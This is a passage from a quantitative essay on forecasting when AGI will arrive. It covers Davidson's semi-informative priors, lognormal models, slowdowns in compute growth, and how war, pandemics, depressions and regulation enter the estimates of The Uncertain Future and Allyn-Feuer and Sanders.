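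The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *k* more years is 363/(363 + *k*). The median wait is therefore 363 more years. It was 299 years in 1956, and each year without AGI has added roughly one more. The wait has a 10% chance of lasting more than 3,267 years, and its mean is infinite. The calculation includes no wars or bans, and it assumes that AGI is possible.

The 1/300 came from four comparisons, all of which Davidson called fairly weak:

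- Technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such lists leave out. His conservative reading was a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1/300, and his optimistic one was 1/50.
- Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. A first-trial probability above 1/100 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.
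- Past inventions that transformed work and society. Counting two of them gave an upper limit of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. Halving the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, but it makes the tail much heavier. Counting from 1956, the chance that 10,000 years of effort all fail rises from 3% to 12%. The mean arrival date therefore depends almost entirely on the number of virtual successes.

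Davidson also defined trials by effort instead of time. One version counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, and another counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI training run. Both inputs were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. His overall forecast weighted these two versions and the time-based one equally, with an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. It gave 8% by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and 20% by 2100. The median falls after 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

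The versions based on effort can have very long tails, even without a disaster. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays level, the chance of no AGI after 10,000 years of effort is 51%. Each trial is a 1% increase in the total work done so far, and a constant workforce takes longer and longer to complete each one.

### Objections, and what has changed since 2021

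Davidson's basic model makes the first year of research the most likely year for success, which is implausible if AGI needs many steps. To address this, he built versions in which several independent parts must all succeed. If the chance of success in the first century is kept at 25%, requiring two parts raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. These versions assign less probability to the 1950s and 1960s and some of the difference to the present. But the estimate rises only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts remain. If three independent parts were still missing in 2020, even Laplace's generous starting point would give less than 1% by 2036.

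The framework also excludes evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson lowered the near-term figures for that reason, because the systems of the day were clearly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Applied mechanically today, the yearly version would give a lower estimate with each year that passes without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, six more years of failure would reduce the chance of it arriving in the following ten years to 2.6%. AI systems improved enormously in those six years, but the calculation treats them like six years without progress. Chen and colleagues would also dispute the one observation it does use, that AGI has not arrived.

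Davidson's figures for computing power have gone out of date faster. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that by 2036 computing would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest run would cost $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. The conservative case implies a run of about 6.5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. In a reply to a June 2025 essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected runs of 10^27 operations soon, eleven years ahead of that schedule. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need a thousand times as much computation as the largest models did when it was written. Training runs would then reach the aggressive case about six years early.

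Correcting these inputs changes the forecast much less than adding the evidence Davidson deliberately left out, about what AI systems can now do. In his own results, moving from the conservative to the aggressive case raised the computation-based estimate for 2036 only from 11% to 20%. The report is out of date as a forecast for the next decade, but it still shows how a forecaster can arrive at a median centuries away without assuming any catastrophe.

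### Multiplied factors and the lognormal

A lognormal forecast avoids the problem of the first year. If its median is ten years and σ = 1, the hazard starts near zero, rises to about 8% per year at six years, and then falls slowly to 4% per year at fifty.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the usual argument for a lognormal waiting time. The Uncertain Future is a web tool that asks visitors for their estimates piece by piece and combines them into a forecast of human-level AI. Adding many independent random quantities tends to produce a bell curve, and multiplying them tends to produce a lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The wait for AI may well be such a product, if it depends on how much computation AI needs, how efficiently programmers use that computation and how much each unit costs.

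Suppose that four such factors are each uncertain by a factor of 1.9 in either direction, with 80% confidence. If they are independent, their product has σ = 1, and a median of ten years implies a mean of 16.5. But the factors may not be independent. The tool's FAQ states that it assumes independence for simplicity, and gives a counterexample. If copying a brain turns out to require detail down to single neurons, it will need both better scanners and bigger computers. In the extreme case, where all four factors rise and fall together, σ is 2, the mean is 74 years and the 90th percentile is 130. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every factor, yet one could have a mean more than four times the other's because they disagree about how the factors are correlated.

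A lognormal also needs a zero point, a date before which arrival is impossible, and The Uncertain Future uses 1950. This choice affects how long the tail is. If a forecast has a median of 2040 and a 90th percentile of 2060, its 99th percentile is 2080 with a zero point of 1950 and 2096 with a zero point of 2026. The 1950 version also puts about 14% of the probability on years before 2026, which the forecaster would now have to remove.

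Davidson was wary of using lognormals for researchers' effort and computation. Each of his trials is a percentage increase, so on that scale a lognormal is a bell curve, and its tail falls very fast. He thought this could be reasonable only for someone who knows an amount of effort that would almost certainly be enough. One candidate is the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at about 10^41 operations.

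His own method has the opposite weakness. Suppose AGI needs at least 10^20 operations, and a forecaster is 90% sure that 10^40 will be enough. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial and the method assumes one virtual success, it puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. The tail is so long that leaving only 10% of the probability above 10^40 requires putting most of the rest near 10^20.

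### Slower growth in computing power after 2030

The yearly chance of success can also fall without anyone learning about the hazard, if the resources behind progress start to grow more slowly. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year. In the June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that this growth can't last beyond the decade, because chips, electricity and the share of the world economy spent on training all have limits. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, where researchers will already have found the easy improvements, "so the yearly probability of AGI craters".

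He summed this up as "AGI timelines are very lognormal", but his argument implies a hazard that falls more steeply than a lognormal's. His median date for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does was 2032. A lognormal with that median and σ = 1, starting in 2025, has a hazard that peaks at about 12% a year in 2029 and falls only gradually, to near 8% in 2045.

The forecast depends heavily on how far the hazard falls. A constant hazard of 10% a year gives a median of 7 years and a 90th percentile of 23. If the hazard halves after four years, the median becomes 10 years and the 90th percentile 42. If it instead falls to a tenth of its initial value, they become 33 and 194 years.

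*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns the argument into a model of the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, it depends on training computation and on algorithms, and improving the algorithms takes experiments that also need computation. If computation grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore grows half as fast too.

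They tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models within each family share algorithms but differ in size. Time horizon rose with training computation in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top, though they regarded two families as limited evidence. They then made a forecast using OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the forecast arrival of AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

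The delay is longer for harder milestones, because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. The delay stretches the right tail of the forecast much more than the early part, so it hardly matters to someone who expects transformative AI by 2029.

The model assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, that computation limits the improvement of algorithms and research labour doesn't. If AI systems can do the research, labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips, and progress might speed up just as the growth of computation slows. A co-author of *AI 2027* made this objection in a comment under Patel's essay. He expected AI to automate its own research soon after it surpassed human programmers, so he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. METR takes a middle position in *Measuring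 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expects limits on computation to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss, and it expects substantial automation of AI research once the time horizon reaches tens of hours.

By late 2026, forecasts showed the slowdown more clearly than the data did. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI points out that their share can't keep rising indefinitely, and that faster growth in the total would require dramatic economic changes because capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year. If growth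 in the laboratories' computing power drops from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the number of Davidson's computation trials per year falls by a third.

Other limits may bring a further drop. The largest data centres take years to build. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach their most economical length, about nine months, around 2027. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion, as TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* reported. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the laboratories, tighter financing and delays to American data centres. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the total area of chips shipped from 2026 to 2030 fell by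 only 17%, though that total includes the earlier years, for which the forecast changed less.

Progress could also stall completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes four broad scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers plausible, and one of them is a complete stall. Possible causes include limited access to computation and a large fall in investment.

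*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. Growth would then be roughly half as fast as it is now, and in Davidson's terms the yearly chance of transformative AI would also halve. A fall of a third to a half in that chance is easier to defend than a collapse, but even the smaller fall depends on AI systems not taking over the research.

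## Models that enter catastrophe as a separate factor

A forecasting model can distinguish catastrophe from slow research by taking the chance of catastrophe as a separate input and combining it with the technical forecast at the end. The web tool The Uncertain Future uses a yearly rate of catastrophe and runs the calculation to 2070. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) assigns each kind of catastrophe a single probability of causing the 2043 deadline to be missed, and combines the factors by multiplication.

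### Why the tool's makers distrusted single storylines

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented the tool as a way to avoid forecasting by storytelling. AI's arrival depends on many variables, which allow a great many scenarios, but the best-known futurists each followed only one. Considering more scenarios doesn't fully solve this problem, because even experts put too much confidence in the ones they can easily picture. Extrapolating a trend avoids storytelling, but the trend can break when the conditions behind it change. Policymakers who rely on either method tend to neglect what the paper calls the "everything else" category of events.

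Visitors to the tool therefore enter a probability distribution for each component. They estimate separately how long computer chips will keep improving, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption is. A visitor who knows nothing about nuclear weapons can use an expert's estimate from a list beside the question. Two visitors who disagree about AI can find out which component they disagree about.

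Rayhawk and colleagues noted that many users' main storyline turns out to have less than half of their probability. If five independent components each have an 80% chance of going as expected, the chance that all five do is 33%.

The "heavy-tailed" distributions in the paper's title are mostly lognormals. In the disaster questions, the heavy tail is in the yearly rate of disaster, not in the arrival date. A visitor may think 0.2% a year is about right but still give some probability to 4%, and that possibility matters a lot.

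### From a yearly rate to a chance of disaster

The tool covers two kinds of disaster. One is a nuclear war big enough to seriously set back science worldwide. The other is anything else that would delay human-level AI by decades or centuries, such as runaway climate change, an engineered plague, economic collapse or a world government that restricts technology. For each kind, the visitor enters a typical yearly rate and a range of uncertainty, once for 2010 and once for 2070.

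*A8 Math*, a technical page on the tool's website, sets out the rest of the calculation:

1. Draw a number *z* from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the world's "disaster-proneness", and it stays the same in every year.
2. Find the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of the logarithm of the disaster rate for each year, by moving in a straight line from the 2010 values to the 2070 values.
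3. Set the logarithm of that year's rate to *m* + *zs*. With a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 2 and a disaster-proneness of 0.5, the result is 7.
4. Add up the yearly rates to get a total *H*. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 1 − e^(−*H*).
5. Average that chance over all values of *z*.

Visitors could also load presets based on published opinions. The values for non-nuclear disasters appear to be base-10 logarithms of yearly rates. The median in the "Rees" preset, for example, is −2.3010, the logarithm of 0.005. If so, the presets imply the following risks over the sixty years.

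| Preset | Opinion behind it | Median yearly rate | Risk at the median rate | Risk averaged over disaster-proneness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinberg | Oil production will peak, which will end technological development | 2%, falling to 0.5% | 48% | 51% |
| Rees | Humanity has a 50% chance of extinction this century | 0.5% | 26% | 29% |
| Bostrom | People underestimate such risks, because nobody survives to learn from extinction | 0.2% | 11% | 23% |
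| Nelson | People have often predicted the end of the world, and it has never come | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.2% or less |

The Bostrom median is less than half the Rees median, but the averaged risks are close because the Bostrom preset is much wider. It gives a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.01% a year and a 5% chance that it is above 3.9%. At a rate of 3.9%, a disaster within sixty years is about 90% likely. Such high rates raise the average far more than very low rates can lower it, so a visitor who entered only a best guess would miss half of the risk that the Bostrom preset implies.

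With each world's disaster-proneness fixed, the Bostrom preset gives a 23% risk. If the tool drew a new value each year, the risk would be 44%, because every world would eventually have a few very dangerous years. A fixed value keeps the danger concentrated in the disaster-prone worlds, so each year without a disaster is evidence that this world is one of the safer ones, just as each year without AI lowers the estimate of an unknown arrival hazard. A fixed value is more sensible, since whatever makes one decade dangerous, such as large nuclear arsenals, usually persists into the next.

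The makers converted opinions into annual rates only roughly. A rate of 0.5% a year compounds to 39% over a century, not the 50% attributed to the astronomer Martin Rees. Reaching 50% would take 0.69% a year, which raises the sixty-year figure from 26% to 34%. This error is small compared with the 250-fold gap between the Rees and Nelson medians.

Finally, the tool assumes that nuclear war and the other disasters are independent, so it combines them by adding the two probabilities and subtracting their product. A 10% chance of nuclear war and a 23% chance of another disaster give a 31% chance of at least one. If instability makes both more likely, they overlap more and the combined chance is lower, though it can't fall below 23%.

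### The chance of either event

The tool's last step brings in AI. According to *A10 Math*, the chance that something has disrupted business as usual by a given year is

P(disaster) + P(AI) − P(disaster) × P(AI)

If the two events are independent, this is the chance that at least one of them has happened. It does not show which came first. Suppose a visitor's answers give AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2070 and disaster a 30% chance of happening by then. The formula gives 79%. Someone glancing at the final graph might mistake 79% for the chance of AI, but a risk of disaster can't raise that chance above the original 70%.

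If AI has a 70% chance of arriving without a disaster, and disaster has an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance that AI arrives first depends on the timing. It is 49% if all the disaster risk comes before AI could arrive, 70% if all the risk comes after the period in which AI could arrive, and 61% under the competing-risks formula if both hazards are constant. The chance that at least one of the two happens is 79% in all three cases.

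The Uncertain Future stops at a catastrophe, the arrival of AI or the year 2070, whichever comes first. Its combined curve gives the chance that a catastrophe or AI has come by a given year, which is what its makers wanted to know. The separate AI curve is an undisrupted forecast, so neither curve is an all-in forecast. A visitor could get one by multiplying each year's rise in the AI curve by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, then adding up the results.

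Even that all-in forecast would leave out recovery. The tool includes disasters that would set progress back by decades or centuries, but it treats the first one as a permanent halt. This makes little difference for a disaster in 2050, since a setback of a few decades would last beyond 2070 anyway. But a disaster in 2015 that set progress back thirty years would have left another twenty-five before 2070 in which AI could still arrive.

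In their FAQ, the makers warned that the independence assumptions may not hold, because a visitor might be too optimistic about every technology at once, or unsure about a general rate of progress that affects them all. The errors would then add up instead of cancelling out, making both very early arrival and long-lasting stagnation more likely than the tool shows. They also pointed out that, in the model, enhanced human intelligence can speed up AI research but not the risks.

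That last asymmetry directly affects the disaster calculation. If a faster world also develops engineered plagues sooner, danger is highest where AI would arrive soonest. In the earlier two-world example, that pattern gave AI an 89% chance of coming first, compared with 82% when danger and speed were independent. The tool treats them as independent, so it may overstate how often disasters prevent AI's arrival. It may understate this if war and poverty are what slow progress.

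### Ten factors and a deadline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043. They were answering a contest question from Open Philanthropy, which required them to use a milestone far more demanding than most. The AI must be able to perform nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. An AI that outperforms every scientist doesn't qualify if it costs more than they do or can't control a robot.

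They got there by multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
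| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps, which are technical, multiply to an undisrupted forecast of 1.06%. The last five cover the risks of war, pandemic, depression, regulation and AI-caused delay. They multiply to a 38% chance of avoiding derailment, which lowers the all-in forecast to 0.40%. The estimate is low mainly because of the technical steps, which divide the probability by 94, while the derailments together divide it by less than three. The third step alone, on running costs, divides it by more than six.

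The same 38% would matter much more to an optimist who gives the technical steps an 80% chance, because multiplying by it lowers the forecast to 30%. Oddly, the best-known model with a large allowance for catastrophe reaches a conclusion that barely depends on it.

### The war estimate and the cost of a short delay

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that a world otherwise on track for transformative AGI has a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and that such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying AGI beyond that year. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war delays AGI beyond 2042, so the war factor, the chance of avoiding such a delay, is 70%. They focus on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, and draw on published forecasts of an invasion.

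A 40% chance spread evenly over about twenty years is a hazard of 2.5% a year. That is five times the halt hazard of 0.5% used in the earlier examples, but the two numbers measure different things. The 40% is the chance of a setback, usually not a very long one. If a war broke out in 2035 and stopped the work for three years, it would have no effect on an AGI due in 2033, and one due in 2038 would arrive in 2041, still within the deadline. But an AGI due in 2042 would slip to 2045 and count as a failure, just as if the war had ended civilisation.

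The damage from a short delay therefore depends on what share of on-time arrivals would come just before the deadline. Here is the share that a five-year delay would push past a deadline twenty years away, if the delay began before the work was finished.

| Pattern of arrivals before the deadline | Share that misses it |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 20% a year | 3% |
| Evenly spread over the twenty years | 25% |
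| Cumulative probability rising with the fifth power of time | 76% |

A forecaster should expect roughly the last pattern when success needs five independent steps, each with a small, constant hazard rate of completion. The chance of finishing each step grows in proportion to time, so the chance of finishing all five grows with the fifth power of time. Even a one-year delay would then make 23% of the on-time arrivals late.

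The paper justifies its high derailment odds on the grounds that transformative AGI is so unlikely by 2043 that any success would come near the end of the period, with little time to spare. On its technical estimates, a 75% chance that a severe war would cause a missed deadline is reasonable, but that figure would be far too high for someone who expects the milestone in 2030. The paper advises readers who think AGI is five to ten years away to lower the derailment odds. Lower odds make sense on that timeline because there is less time for a war to start and more time to recover from one before 2043.

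Most of the 62% therefore isn't probability of "never", or even of a very late date. The same paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, later gave an off-the-cuff 3% by 2053 and listed the time to "recover from rare setbacks" among the advantages of ten more years. Together with the estimate for 2043, these figures imply an average hazard of about 0.02% a year until 2043, 0.3% a year in the following decade and 1.1% a year for the rest of the century. Sanders described the forecast as an S-curve, with progress very unlikely in the short term and more promising in the medium term. After that, the yearly chance falls again, because a long wait suggests that something important is missing.

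### Do the derailments overlap?

When the authors discussed the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic suspected them of counting the same disruptions several times. The critic argued that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were causally linked, and would have combined all the delays into a single factor. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past hundred years look fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each one assuming the others did not occur.

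If each probability is conditional on the earlier derailments not happening, multiplying them is correct however strongly the disasters are linked, because the calculation doesn't require independence. But it is unclear whether anyone can make such estimates without slipping back to the ordinary chance of a pandemic or a depression.

This objection can raise the forecast only so far. In the extreme case, war and regulation would always occur together, and the smaller dangers would occur only in worlds that those two had already derailed. The chance of avoiding all five would then be 70%, and the estimate would rise from 0.40% to 0.74%, which is still tiny. The objection does matter for the optimist who gives the technical steps an 80% chance, whose forecast with the dangers included would rise from 30% to 56%.

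The depression factor is easier to check against history. The paper assumes a 0.5% yearly chance of a severe depression, or about 10% over twenty years, and a 5% chance that one derails AGI in that period, which implies that about half of severe depressions would do so. Another critic thought one in ten was more likely, and saw no effect from past financial crises on the number of papers, patents and researchers in various fields, the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. This is decent evidence about ordinary crises, but a depression that cut off money for data centres could do more harm now that AI research depends on them. Using one in ten would raise the factor from 95% to 99%, but the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

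### What the later probabilities assume

A deeper problem is the order of the steps. The first five describe a world that already has the algorithms, the robots and the chips. If that happens before 2043 at all, it probably happens in the last year or two, which leaves hardly any time for a war to interrupt it. The critic asked why the chance of derailment is still 62%.

The authors answered that a derailment comes before the milestone and prevents it. They meant the first five factors to give the chance of developing transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five to give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world otherwise on track. This is a coherent way to combine an undisrupted forecast with a risk of interruption, but it means the table's ten steps aren't in chronological order, although they appear to be.

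This reading raises a new problem, however, because a world on track for transformative AGI differs from the present one. Its chip production is growing massively, perhaps in many countries, so losing Taiwan's factories would do less damage. The authors called this a great criticism and conceded that their odds of a Taiwan derailment might be too high, because they had relied too much on where factories are today. The size of any error depends on when the war happens. An invasion in 2028 would come before most of the new factories existed. By 2040 the factories might be there, but the schedule would have no room for even a short delay.

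Regulation raises a similar problem. Strict rules would also slow progress in algorithms and hardware, so if both have advanced quickly, strict rules are probably not in place. One critic was willing to accept the 70% for regulation but preferred to leave it out, because they wanted discussions of AI risk to describe what happens if nobody acts. The resulting forecast would assume no deliberate halt but still account for wars, so it would match neither the paper's undisrupted forecast nor its all-in one.

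Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the factors stood for events. A war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so in his view the 70% was only the ratio between a forecast that takes war into account and one that doesn't. He also thought that multiplying the factors ignores how success in one place can make up for failure in another. Five independent quantities, each distributed on a bell curve, have a 1 in 32 chance of all being above average, but their sum is above average half the time. The authors replied that the 70% was the chance that war wouldn't delay AGI beyond the deadline, not the chance of peace, and that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay.

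That reply works for war but much less well for the technical steps, where Christiano's example is stronger. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and cheaper chips make up for inefficient algorithms. The paper's estimate for chip production allows for some of this by covering a wide range of possible needs. But a reader can accept all five of the paper's derailment factors and still reject the 1.06%.

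Other critics invoked what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and overlooking the alternative routes. One defender of the method thought it too early to call this a fallacy, because the charge rested on two examples, only one of which had clearly failed, and businesses often estimate their sales by multiplying the chances of each step. Rayhawk and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, that people find a detailed story too convincing when they hear it whole. People may also find such a story too doubtful when they have to judge it piece by piece. The Uncertain Future's FAQ sensibly addresses both problems by recommending that forecasters estimate the whole as well as the pieces, since at least one answer must be wrong if the two differ wildly.

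### Could war or rivalry bring the date forward?

In the ten-factor model, catastrophes can only delay AGI. But a threat of war could also start a race to build it, as happened with nuclear weapons. One critic estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The critic put the chance higher if the war began by 2030 and close to zero if it began in 2041.

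Another critic turned the idea into a model by adding "rerailments", extreme events that bring a late project back within the deadline. The three examples were an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that would otherwise miss the deadline, the chance of at least one rescue is 14%. The forecast then becomes

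0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

which is more than thirty times the original. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. The authors had left 99% of the probability in worlds that miss the deadline for technical reasons, so even a small chance of rescuing one adds a lot. With a 1% chance for each rerailment, the forecast is still about 3%.

The critic admitted that rescue is harder than derailment if the authors' technical numbers are right, because the successful worlds barely make the deadline while many of the others miss it by decades. A 5% chance that a race makes up for thirty years of missing work is generous. The authors still accepted the critic's main point. They had not assigned any probability to such events, and said that doing so was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

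The same correction hardly matters for the optimist. Starting from 80%, the derailments alone lower the estimate to 30%, and adding three rerailments at 5% each raises it only to 33%, because few worlds need rescuing and many can still go wrong. In a related remark about the original estimate, Christiano said that disruptions usually slow technology down but also tend to raise very small probabilities by adding uncertainty. A model that includes only derailments is therefore a fair approximation only for someone who already expects success.

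### Which inputs are out of date

The forecast depends mainly on its estimates for the technical steps, several of which look less plausible now than they did in 2023.

The algorithms are the clearest case. The 2023 paper said that nobody clearly had the algorithms and data for AGI yet, and it gave researchers a 60% chance of finding suitable algorithms by 2043. In 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. The contest's definition of AGI requires more than that, including physical skills, but 60% by 2043 now looks too low.

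The estimate of running costs rested on a weak comparison between AI and the human brain, which assumed that each firing of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is worth roughly a million arithmetic operations. Christiano objected that AI already matched people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation this would imply. He argued that if driving a car takes a tenth of a brain, it would require about 10^16 operations a second even at a thousandth of the central estimate of the brain's computation. Existing self-driving cars used about 10^14, so on these assumptions it would be very surprising if they ever drove well.

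Waymo has since sold driverless rides to the public in several American cities. This is strong evidence against the brain comparison, although the cars also rely on detailed maps and occasional human help. In the 2023 discussion, the authors said they could be persuaded to lower their figure by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would raise the final estimate to between 0.65% and 0.9%. Critics pointed out at the time that the language model GPT-4 already cost far less for written work than a person paid $25 an hour.

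Driving was also an important example for the second step, on learning speed. Sanders argued that cars were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do, despite billions of dollars of investment, because an AI has to try things in the real world, gather data and then try again. The cars' success shows that this obstacle can be overcome, but not that it can be overcome quickly, since companies spent many years and drove millions of miles to get there. The 40% therefore needs raising, but by less than the running-cost factor.

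Chip production has grown faster than a cautious forecaster would have assumed in 2023, as the Epoch AI figures cited earlier show. The paper's 46% estimate might still be defensible if early AGI needed 10^30 operations or more to train, a possibility raised in the paper. But the largest training runs have used less than a hundredth of that, and the abilities of the resulting models suggest that the requirement was set too high.

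The 2023 estimate has held up best on robots, because that step requires both good machines and enormous numbers of them. The paper argued that many people would steer a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any employers hired them to do so, a sign that the robots' bodies, and not just their software, were inadequate. Whether employers hire remote operators is still a useful test, because it separates the limits of the machine from those of the AI that controls it.

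Small revisions to the step probabilities compound because the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a reader gives the five technical steps illustrative probabilities of 95%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 80%, none of which is extreme. Their product is 14%, thirteen times the original. With the derailment factors unchanged, the all-in forecast is 5%, so derailment removes 9 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original.

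The derailment factors should change too. About sixteen years are left before the deadline instead of twenty. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a severe war falls from 40% to 34%, and the chance that war derails progress falls from 30% to 25%. If the technical steps are now likely to finish earlier, a severe war would more often leave time to recover, so the 75% chance that such a war causes a missed deadline should fall as well.

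## How often interruptions happen and how long they last

To work out how far wars, plagues and bans move an arrival date, a forecaster needs the yearly hazard of each and the length of the delay it would cause. Published forecasts usually give the chance of an event before a stated date. If that chance is *p* over *n* years and the hazard is constant, the yearly hazard is −ln(1 − *p*)/*n*, so a 5% chance over twenty years is about 0.26% a year. Estimates of the delay's length are much rarer, and for the worst disasters they are mostly guesses.

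### Nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Their answers are shown below with some older surveys listed in the paper and two forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

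| Event | Forecasters | Chance | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear detonation in war by 2050 | 501 Metaculus users, 2025 | 25% | 1.2% |
| At least one offensive detonation by 2050 | 146 Metaculus users, 2025 | 52% | 3% |
| At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
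| Same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same | US public, 2024 | 10% | 0.5% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |

The two Metaculus figures should be nearly equal, but the hazards they imply differ by a factor of 2.5. The 25% is the November 2025 forecast for tetraspace's *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (2020). In July 2025, users answering Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021) gave a 48% chance of fewer than one, which leaves 52% for one or more. The 25% probably deserves more weight, because more people contributed to it and a yes-or-no question is harder to answer carelessly than one that requires a whole distribution.

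Most of that probability is for wars that might not delay AI at all. In Metaculus' *Will the total yield of nuclear weapons offensively detonated by 2050 exceed 1000Mt*, users gave only an 8% chance that, if any weapons were detonated, the explosions would total more than 1,000 megatons. Multiplying either forecast by 8% gives a yearly hazard between 0.08% and 0.17%, which is inside the range from Williams and colleagues. Only 16 people answered that question, so this is weak support.

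The superforecasters' figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2022 one group gave 0.05% a year for a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, and in the later survey a different group gave the same rate for a war that kills at least 10 million. The second rate should be higher, because it includes all the larger wars.

The hazard also changes from year to year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters working for Metaculus gave a median probability of 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear exchange, according to *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting nuclear risk in 2022*. They defined such an exchange as the United States and Russia each launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. Their estimate is seven times the superforecasters' long-run rate, even though it covers a much narrower event.

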